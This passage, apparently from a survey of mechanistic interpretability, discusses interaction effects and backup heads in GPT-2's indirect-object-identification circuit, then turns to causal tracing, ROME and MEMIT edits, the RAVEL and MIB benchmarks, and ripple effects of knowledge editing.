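Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that ordinary activation patching already includes such dependences in its results. Their derivation works for any pair of clean and corrupted inputs. In their main IOI experiments, the corrupted sentence has the same structure as the clean one but three unrelated names, and the readout Y is always the logit of the clean sentence's right name minus the logit of its wrong name. To test one head, they need four runs:

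- Y(c, c), the clean run.
- Y(x, c), the clean run with the head's output copied from the corrupted run.
- Y(c, x), the corrupted run with the head's output copied from the clean run.
- Y(x, x), the corrupted run.

Most patching studies remove the head from the clean run and report the loss. The alternative is to add the head's clean output to the corrupted run and record the gain, which can reach the readout only through that head. This gives

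measured effect = Y(c, c) − Y(x, c)

pure effect = Y(c, x) − Y(x, x)

interaction = measured effect − pure effect = Y(c, c) − Y(x, c) − Y(c, x) + Y(x, x).

Head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) is one of the name movers. Adding its clean output to the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Removing it from the clean run, the standard measurement, lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, about a ninth as much. The interaction is therefore 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. Measured by removal, L9H9 drops from first place to twelfth among the 144 heads.

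| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H6 is a more extreme case. It copies the right name, but removing it from the clean run improves the answer, so it ranks 142nd by measured effect.

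The interaction is −1 when a signal from either the head or the rest of the network is enough to produce the output, because removing the head from the clean run has no effect and adding it to the corrupted run raises the output by 1. The interaction is +1 when the output needs both signals, because removing the head lowers the output by 1 and adding it has no effect. The earlier table of rules gave these cases the opposite signs because it subtracted the separate losses from the joint loss. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the same convention to compare two components, and call the result a cross-interaction. A positive cross-interaction means that each component matters more once the other is gone.

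Ranking heads by pure effect would restore the name movers but lose other parts of the circuit. The nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads all rank in the top 26 by measured effect, but only L5H5 does by pure effect, in 19th place. These heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and that information changes the answer only if the heads that use it are also working. A component can have a near-zero measured effect because another component can substitute for it, and a necessary component can have a near-zero pure effect because it depends on others to affect the output. A near-zero value on either measure is therefore not enough to establish that the output doesn't depend on the component.

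### When the interaction disappears

Let z be the residual stream in the corrupted run, just after the head writes to it. Switching the head to its clean output changes the stream by m, and switching everything else that feeds into the stream at that point changes it by r. If Ψ stands for all the later computation up to the readout, then

interaction = Ψ(z + m + r) − Ψ(z + r) − Ψ(z + m) + Ψ(z).

Suppose Ψ is affine, meaning that it multiplies the stream by fixed weights w and adds a constant. Adding m then changes the readout by w·m whether or not r is present, so the measured and pure effects are equal and the interaction is zero. If Ψ squares a single number instead, the interaction is 2mr. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version for smooth networks:

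interaction = mᵀ H r,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore small if the head's output barely changes, if the rest of the stream barely changes, or if the later layers respond almost linearly.

The choice of corrupted prompt affects the size of both changes. The table shows how closely the rankings by measured effect and by pure effect agree, where 1 means an identical order.

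| Task and model | How the prompts differ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | A different starting year | 0.513 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 XL | A different starting year | 0.10 |

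When the two rankings have an agreement of 0.15 or 0.10, the list of the most important heads depends mostly on whether the experimenter removed heads from a clean run or added them to a corrupted one. Choosing very similar prompts makes the rankings agree, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. For example, if the corrupted sentence only swaps the names, one name still occurs twice, and all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by measured effect. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names.

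Compiled Tracr models have few interactions for a different reason. Each operation reads only the variables the program assigns to it. Patching a component can therefore produce an interaction only if a later operation combines that component's output with something else that differs between the two inputs, for example by comparing two counts. This explains why Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no interaction as large as 0.00001 in 99 of the 129 compiled programs. In the other 30, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

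A circuit-finding method that removes components one at a time therefore encounters almost no interactions between components on these benchmarks. It could recover every compiled circuit perfectly and still miss the backup components in GPT-2.

### Why removing every head costs less than removing the circuit

Interactions between groups of heads can be larger than those between single heads. On 1,000 IOI prompts, Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their outputs on corrupted prompts, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads caused the smaller drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, so the result isn't due to a few unusual prompts. Shi and colleagues had seen the same effect when they ablated edges.

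The loss from removing both groups is the sum of their separate losses plus the cross-interaction:

3.68 ≈ 4.75 (the circuit) + 1.44 (the other 118 heads) − 2.52 (the cross-interaction).

Removing the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has been removed. Without the circuit, then, these heads push the model towards the wrong name. A single number can't describe their effect, because even its direction depends on whether the circuit is present.

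### Finding backups by removing the main components first

In principle, we could find every backup by testing all combinations of heads, but even 20 heads have more than a million combinations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* asks a narrower question: if we already know some of the main components, which others matter more once those are gone? For a known set S and a candidate head u:

1. Remove u from the intact model and record how the logits change.
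2. Remove S instead, and use the resulting logits as a new baseline.
3. Remove S and u together, and record how the logits differ from that baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

The "size" is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, so computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answer. The score combines every interaction between u and the members of S, including those that involve several members at once, without measuring each separately. With three name movers in S, scoring the other 141 heads takes 283 runs over the set of prompts, plus the clean run.

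The paper proves that some backups are impossible to find by examining components one at a time in the intact model. Let q be 1 while the main components work and 0 once someone removes them. Let b and n be two other components, each with activation 1, and let

output = constant + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w.

While q is 1, the factor (1 − q) is zero, so b has zero gradient and removing it doesn't change the output. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the formula, and the two components have the same activation. But when q is 0, b supplies the whole signal w, while n still has no effect.

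The proof covers only scores that measure each component by itself. Real backups may leave other traces in the intact model. In GPT-2, the backups' outputs tend to grow and shrink with those of the name movers, and ranking heads by this pattern identifies the documented backups almost as well as the conditional score does.

How much the backups hide is clear from the damage. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57 in these experiments, which used zero ablation.

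| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from removing each head alone | Loss from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Conditional scoring recovered the eight documented backups with an AUC of 0.941, where AUC is the probability that a random backup ranks above a random other head and 0.5 is chance. The best standard method for estimating each head's importance in the intact model, a gradient-based one, reached 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads instead, matched to the name movers in depth and in how much they disturbed the output, gave an average AUC of about 0.40 across 16 sets, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

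The benchmark favours the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their effects after knocking out the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore built a second set of five likely backups from attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. The conditional score identified these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for removing heads one at a time. This makes it much less likely that the high score only reflects how the original labels were made.

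The next experiment tested whether adding the recovered heads makes the circuit more complete. The measure was incompleteness, the difference between how much removing the name movers hurts the full model and how much it hurts the circuit. A circuit without backups had an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced this to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. The documented circuit had an incompleteness of 0.30. But adding the heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed gave the lowest value, 0.18, even though that ranking is much worse at identifying backups. This test is weaker than the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues, which covers the removal of any subset of the circuit.

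The evidence from other models is less favourable to the method. In eight models from six families, the experiment removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten more that each method selected, then measured the damage to the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence. Removing the heads selected by the conditional score did more damage than removing random ones in all eight models, by an average factor of 6.70. Selecting heads by a gradient score from the intact model gave a similar average factor of 6.86. Removing ten ordinary induction heads would also do much more damage than removing random ones, so the test shows that the selected heads matter to the behaviour, but not that they are dormant backups. In a more direct test on GPT-2 small, across four kinds of primary component, the conditional score only weakly predicted how much each head contributed to repair, with an average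 rank correlation of 0.12.

### Which heads take over

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured each of the eight backups separately, and their results seem to conflict with this. Only four of the eight attend to the right name and copy it, as name movers do. Three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present.

| Backup head | Behaves like a name mover | Effect with name movers present | Change once they are removed |
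|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Yes | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Yes | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | Yes | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 | Yes | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | In part | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| L11H9 | In part | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | No | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| L11H2 | No | −0.359 | +0.596 |

L11H2 and L10H2 account for about four fifths of the total increase. L11H2 normally favours the wrong name, and begins to favour the right one only after the name movers are removed.

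The two papers ablated heads differently, which could explain the conflict. Vaidvanathan and colleagues copied activations from a matching sentence with three unrelated names, whereas *Conditional Co-Ablation* mostly used zeros. But the conditional score did slightly better with other replacements, with an AUC of 0.974 for means, 0.961 for activations from random prompts and positions, and 0.963 for random noise. This suggests that the backups don't stand out because of zero ablation, but the check isn't conclusive because the replacement activations came from ordinary IOI sentences, in which a name repeats.

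The difference in readouts is a more likely explanation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the difference between two names' logits, while the conditional score measures change across the whole vocabulary. For every documented backup, less than 1% of that change's squared size lies along the direction that separates the two names. A head that started raising both names equally would get a higher conditional score without affecting the difference between them. Some disagreement about individual heads is real, because the conditional score usually put six of the eight backups in its top 20, and those six must include at least one of the three that didn't change. Scoring each head with both readouts under the same ablation would settle whether the readouts explain the rest of the disagreement.

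On average, the papers agree even about the difference between the names. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the mean effect of removing one backup rose from 0.046 to 0.102 once the name movers were gone, and the figures in the table above imply a mean rise of 0.13. Wang and colleagues also didn't require each head's effect to grow. They listed heads whose direct effect exceeded 2% after the knockout, and a weak name mover whose small effect never changed could meet that threshold. "Backup" therefore describes the group better than it describes every head in it.

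### Interactions between groups of heads

Backups are also only part of how GPT-2 compensates. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) removed whole groups of heads from the IOI circuit and subtracted the separate losses from the joint loss. The experiment used four sentence frames, both name orders and 128 name pairs.

| Pair of groups | Cross-interaction, mean ablation | Cross-interaction, zero ablation |
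|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Backups and negative name movers | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The largest interaction is between the name movers and the two negative name movers. Under mean ablation, removing the negative name movers alone raises the logit difference by 2.27, and removing the name movers alone lowers it by 0.30. Removing both groups raises it by only 0.14, compared with the 1.97 expected if the effects were additive. The negative name movers suppress names that earlier heads have already started to copy, so they have little left to suppress once the name movers are gone. The ranking of the three interactions by size was the same for every sentence frame and name order under both ablations, which is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the replacement value.

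Measurements of each head's direct contribution to the answer fit this explanation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the name movers contributed 2.52 to the logit difference before their removal. Afterwards, the backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and the remaining heads' contribution rose by 1.17, so roughly half of the repair came from heads outside the list of backups. Relaxed suppression probably accounts for much of that half, since Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that one negative name mover, L10H7, went from lowering the logit difference by 1.25 to raising it by 0.27.

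These interactions also matter when only some of the heads are missing. Erramilli removed 239 combinations of heads and tried to predict the results. A model that added up the effects of the three groups explained 75% of the variance on combinations it had not seen. Including the interaction between name movers and negative name movers raised this to 89%, while including the one between name movers and backups raised it only to 77%. When all three groups were missing, the separate and pairwise effects together still mispredicted the loss, by 0.32 under mean ablation and 0.60 under zero ablation.

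Some explanations don't need interaction terms. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Erramilli pushed activations along eight directions related to refusing harmful requests. An additive model explained 98.3% of the variance in the response, and adding all 28 pairwise terms produced no detectable improvement. The effects may have been additive because these pushes were much milder interventions than deleting whole heads.

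Backup-like behaviour also occurs outside attention heads and the IOI task. In GPT-2's greater-than circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing the second-layer MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and removing the third-layer MLP lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the separate effects (0.891). The two MLPs partly compensate for each other, a relationship the original account of the circuit did not include.

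Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells, shows the opposite pattern. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated groups of three of its features. For features from the same biological pathway, the joint effect was on average only 59% of the sum of the separate effects. A joint effect below the sum is more typical of components that depend on one another, as in the "both" rule, than of redundancy, which is what Kendiukhov calls it. Ablating true substitutes together would do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Adding up single ablations would therefore overstate the joint damage for these Geneformer features and understate it for the IOI backups.

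### Whether a circuit has to list its backups

A defender of smaller circuits could reply that a circuit describes how the network normally works. Nobody removes the name movers during ordinary use, so a head that matters only after their removal plays no part in the normal computation. This position is legitimate under the earlier definition of spurious independence, because the set of interventions is part of the claim and an author may restrict it to changes in one component at a time. A list of what every component would do after every possible failure would also be too long to serve as an explanation.

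This works for a dormant component, like b in the proof, but the backup heads in GPT-2 are not fully dormant. While the name movers work normally, the eight backups together contribute 0.57 to the logit difference. Their outputs also grow gradually as the name movers weaken. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* weakened the name movers by 25%, the backups' outputs grew by 3.8%, about a quarter of the 15% growth after complete removal. If the name movers are naturally weaker on some prompts, the backups may contribute more on those prompts without any intervention. Measuring the backups on such prompts would test this.

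The reply is also incomplete, because researchers usually learn what the intact network does by removing a component and measuring the loss, which already reflects any compensation by other heads. Someone who ignores compensation would conclude from the figure of 0.294 that L9H9 is a minor head, when it has the largest pure effect in the model. So even an author who leaves the backups out of the final diagram needs to know about them to identify the main components correctly.

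Anyone who wants to change the network needs a diagram that also includes the backups, because deleting the three name movers still leaves a logit difference of 2.29, or 89% of its original value.

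## Whether one stored fact or attribute can be changed without changing others

Backup heads can keep a behaviour going after someone removes the components that normally produce it. People who edit a network usually worry about the opposite problem, that the edit will change too much. For example, they may want to update a model's answer about which team a footballer plays for without changing its answer about his date of birth.

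Expecting such an edit to work means claiming that different facts have separate mechanisms, so that changing one doesn't influence the others, a principle that *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies to language models. Suppose we edit a network so that its answer to question f changes. The claim is that

answer to g after the edit = answer to g before the edit,

for every question g whose right answer doesn't depend on the answer to f.

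The claim that one stored fact can be changed without changing others combines a claim about location, that only one part of the network holds the fact, with a claim about isolation, that changing this part affects nothing else. Either can be true without the other. One layer might hold everything the model knows about Paris, so changing that layer to edit one fact could alter others. Or two layers might each hold a separate copy of a single fact, in which case the fact isn't in one place, even if changing those layers affects nothing else.

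### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing to look for where a fact is stored in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the example prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. Run the model normally. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the encoding of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
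3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the activations at one token and layer (or a few adjacent layers) to their values from the normal run.
4. Record how much of the probability comes back. This is the tracing effect.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues repeated the test while holding the MLPs at their noisy outputs. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs play an essential role in recalling a fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar pattern in GPT-J (6 billion parameters).

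These results guided two editing methods. ROME changes the weights of one MLP in the range that tracing identified, and MEMIT spreads the change over several MLPs.

Causal tracing restores a signal in a damaged run, so it measures what the previous section called a pure effect. A large effect shows that restoring a state is enough to bring back much of the answer. Saying "the fact is stored here" also makes an independence claim, that the rest of the network lacks the fact, which a large effect doesn't establish.

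### Editing at layers where tracing finds little

Hase and colleagues tested whether the traced location predicts where editing works. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to replace each answer with a false one, at nine different layers in turn. If p is the probability of the false answer, then

rewrite score = (p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before).

At most layers of GPT-J, the strength of a fact's tracing effect had close to zero correlation with how easily the fact could be rewritten at that layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13. We would expect a positive correlation if it were best to edit a fact where the model stores it.

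| What predicts the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's scores are so high that there is little variation for tracing to predict. They averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. This seriously limits what the ROME results can show, but Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and in some versions of the task they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across all combinations of method and task, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

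The relationship was closest in a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which fine-tuning had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject. Even there, tracing added only about 3 points. It was no better at predicting isolation, measured by whether an edit to a fact about Paris left the same kind of fact about Marseille unchanged.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing is still useful for showing where representations carry a fact during a run, though not for showing where to intervene to change the model's output. They credit it with revealing the role of early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better at that token than at others. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. They find this puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers usually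 does great damage. Their evidence covers short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Many studies have tested a claimed location by editing it and checking whether the behaviour changes. These results make a successful edit weak evidence for the location, since the edit may work just as well at layers where tracing finds little.

### Why an edit can reach other facts about the same subject

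The form of a ROME edit shows what isolation would require. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to the MLP's output weights W, replacing them with W + uvᵀ. On an input x, the MLP's output therefore changes by

(v · x) u.

The edit leaves another fact alone at this layer only if v · x is zero for that fact's input.

In a GPT-style model, the state x at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The prompts "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was designed by" are identical up to the end of the name, so x is identical there too. An edit at that token that changes the city therefore changes x by exactly the same amount in both prompts. It can leave the designer unchanged only if later layers use the change in the first prompt and ignore it in the second.

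### The RAVEL benchmark

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark that tests isolation directly, by intervening on activations instead of weights. It covers five types of entity, including cities, whose attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. To test a set of directions that supposedly holds a city's country:

1. Run the model on a source prompt about Tokyo and record the activations along those directions.
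2. Run it on a question about the country of Paris, overwriting the same directions. The answer should change from France to Japan.
3. Do the same with questions about the continent and language of Paris. The answers should still be Europe and French.

For an attribute A of an entity with k attributes,

Cause(A) = share of questions about A answered with the source's value,

Iso(A) is the average, over the k − 1 other attributes B, of the share of questions about B that the model still answers with the base's value.

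The overall score, Disentangle, is the average of Cause and Iso. Swapping everything the model stores about the city would tend to give a high Cause and a low Iso, since all of Paris's attributes would be replaced by Tokyo's. Changing nothing would give a Cause near zero and an Iso near 100%, which average to about 50%, so a score of 50% does not show that a method can change one attribute separately.

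Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Meta's Llama2-7B. Two of them, distributed alignment search (DAS) and a method that learns which individual neurons to swap, are trained only for Cause. They also trained multi-task versions of both, with a penalty for changing other attributes. The table gives the results for the country attribute, using cities that were not in the training data.

| Method | Cause | Iso | Average |
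|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 57.0 |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74.2 |
| Selected neurons | 70.6 | 44.8 | 57.7 |
| Multi-task selected neurons | 73.0 | 58.6 | 65.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 70.0 | 40.4 | 55.2 |
| Principal components | 58.6 | 36.3 | 47.5 |

(A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands.)

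DAS changed the country more often than any other method (the Cause score), but the other attributes kept their values only 30.1% of the time (the Iso score). Someone who saw only the Cause score would think DAS had isolated the country. Its training did not discourage it from including directions that also carry the language or the continent. For every method, swapping more directions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

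Multi-task training raised DAS's Iso score by more than 50 points on the same model. Most of the original interference therefore came from the choice of directions, and isn't evidence that Llama2 can't separate a city's country from its other attributes. However, the Cause score fell by 18 points, so the new directions may miss part of what determines the country.

Some attributes were hard to separate with any supervised method, notably country from language and latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues suggest that changing one attribute in such a pair may unavoidably change the other. But language and continent could be separated. Separation also improved with depth. For the country directions found by multi-task DAS, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

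Because Iso is an average, it can be high even when changing a city's country usually changes its language too. Cities have five attributes besides country, so an Iso of 82.7% could result from four of them never changing and language changing 86.5% of the time. Supporting a claim that one attribute is independent of another requires the score for that pair.

Averaged over all five entity types, multi-task DAS scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new prompt templates. Ordinary DAS came next, with 56.5% and 57.3%. Sparse autoencoder features scored 48.6% and 46.8%, and swapping the whole state scored about 40%. Both scored lower than changing nothing would have.

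### Rankings on newer models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes the city questions for country, continent and language. It uses Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and half of the test questions concern the attribute the intervention targets. The score is a single accuracy over both halves, so changing nothing would again give about 50%. The table shows accuracy at each method's best layer, with Gemma first and Llama second.

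| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 / 83 | 67 / 64 | 70 / 70 |
| Selected neurons | 71 / 80 | 65 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72 / 72 | 56 / 57 | 59 / 57 |
| Principal components | 70 / 74 | 53 / 54 | 56 / 57 |
| Whole state | 62 / 62 | 57 / 53 | 56 / 57 |

DAS was the best method in every column, and sparse autoencoder features were on the whole no better than plain neurons. The country scores are modest. DAS's 67% on Gemma could mean that it changed the country in every case where it should, but left the other attributes alone in only 34% of the remaining cases. It could equally mean that it always left the other attributes alone, but changed the country in only 34% of the cases where it should. The combined accuracy is good enough for ranking methods, but it doesn't show whether an attribute is isolated.

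In the IOI task, another task in the benchmark, the score for doing nothing depends on the variable being tested. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) scored interventions on two variables by accuracy. Doing nothing scored 33.3% for the subject's position. It scored 100% for the subject's identity, because changing the identity alone isn't supposed to change the answer.

Two extensions of DAS have since raised the scores on Llama. Both add non-linear functions to the training of the directions, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The simpler one reached 89% for continent and 79% for both country and language. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible maps may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and ask for more controls. The scores alone don't rule out this problem, which was described earlier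 for non-linear alignments.

Unsupervised methods have also improved. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions and describes the directions of variation within each. Using only the centres of the regions, its method scored 86% for continent, slightly above DAS, but scored below DAS for language (64%) and country (59%). Among sparse autoencoders, *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a Cause score of 0.6 and an isolation score of 0.65. Its Cause score is roughly double that of other autoencoders that use a similar number of features. But features that look cleaner by other measures don't necessarily isolate attributes better. *C²R* (2026) made autoencoders less likely to split one concept over several features, but the RAVEL score stayed about the same.

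### When part of a state has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a further reason to distrust a high Cause score. They compare swapping a learned direction with swapping the entire state at the same place. Swapping the whole state involves no training, so it shows what the network itself transmits from there. They prove that for small changes, if we split a state into a direction and everything at right angles to it,

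effect of the whole ≈ effect of the direction + effect of the rest.

A direction can therefore have more effect than the whole state only if the rest of the state moves the answer the opposite way. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classifies the sentiment of a movie review, and DAS learns a direction in the last state before the output. Swapping that direction moved the answer 2.98 times as far as swapping the whole state. By the formula, swapping everything else would move the answer about twice as far as swapping the whole state would, but the opposite way. An explanation that places the sentiment in this direction and treats the rest of the state as irrelevant makes a spurious independence claim.

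The excess comes largely from DAS's usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a stronger shift towards the target answer, even beyond what the network would produce. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They found the same kind of excess in Llama-3.2-3B on RAVEL's task of changing a city's language, where ordinary DAS overshot on all 100 test pairs.

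Accuracy often doesn't show when DAS has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, because it measures only whether the answer changed. Inside the networks, DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 places, but its accuracy was significantly higher at only 8,800 of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of swapping the whole state next to the effect of every learned intervention. For RAVEL, this comparison makes sense for Cause but not for Iso, since swapping the whole state should change the other attributes too.

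### Consequences and side effects of an edit

RAVEL counts any change in another attribute as a failure, even if the change follows from the edit. For example, if Paris were in Japan, it would also be in Asia. An intervention that changed the country but left the continent as Europe would get a perfect isolation score and make the model's answers inconsistent. RAVEL's rule is right for testing whether the network represents the two attributes separately, but to judge an edit, we have to distinguish the changes it implies from other changes.

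Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction with six criteria in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their example adds a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, to a model's stored facts about the musician Prince.

| Criterion | Example | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas's siblings | Should include Prince |
| Compositionality I | Professions of Prince's siblings | Should include Nicholas's |
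| Compositionality II | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) | Should include Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Should include Nicholas |
| Preservation | Prince's sister Tyka Nelson | Should still be his sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Should stay the same |

The results include only edits that worked, and only test questions for which the model knew the relevant facts before the edit. The table shows GPT-2 XL's accuracy after editing on four of the criteria. MEND, the third editing method, trains a second network to produce the weight changes.

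| Method | Relation specificity | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 34.4% | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% |
| ROME | 37.6% | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| MEMIT | 39.1% | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% |

Isolation failed most clearly on the relation specificity questions, which test whether other facts about the same subject stay the same. The model got more than 60% of them wrong after the edit, as one would expect if later layers can't ignore a change to the subject's state. Most of the changes that should have followed from the edit also didn't appear.

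The two kinds of failure have different implications for how the network stores facts. If Prince's list of siblings changes and Nicholas's doesn't, the network may store the two directions of the relation separately, in which case their independence would be genuine. But a wrong answer is evidence of separate storage only if it is the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME in each of three models, and the model had kept its old answer in only 20.5–27% of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a wrong or unrelated answer. Some of these failures were on questions whose answers should have stayed the same, where any failure is necessarily a change. The sample therefore doesn't show how often expected changes failed to appear because of separate storage.

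Edited models got the consequences of a new fact right less often for well-known subjects, which have more facts connected to them. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. The best method overall put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and changed no weights. On LLaMA 7B, it beat ROME by an average of 29 points. A model can therefore infer many of the consequences when the fact is in the prompt, even though editing the weights doesn't produce them.

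These figures describe editing methods from 2021 to 2023 on older models, so they don't measure how much damage current methods do. Later work still distinguishes the two kinds of ripple effect. *ChainEdit* (2025) treats one as beneficial and the other as harmful, and calls logical generalisation the hardest part of the problem.

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that harmful ripple effects come mainly from correlations between facts in the model's internal space, which may not match the connections a person would expect. For a rank-one edit, one can partly check for these effects in advance by computing v · x for the facts that should stay the same. If the value is near zero, the edit barely affects that fact at that layer. A large value shows that the edit does affect the fact there, but one would still have to test whether the edited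 model's answer had changed.
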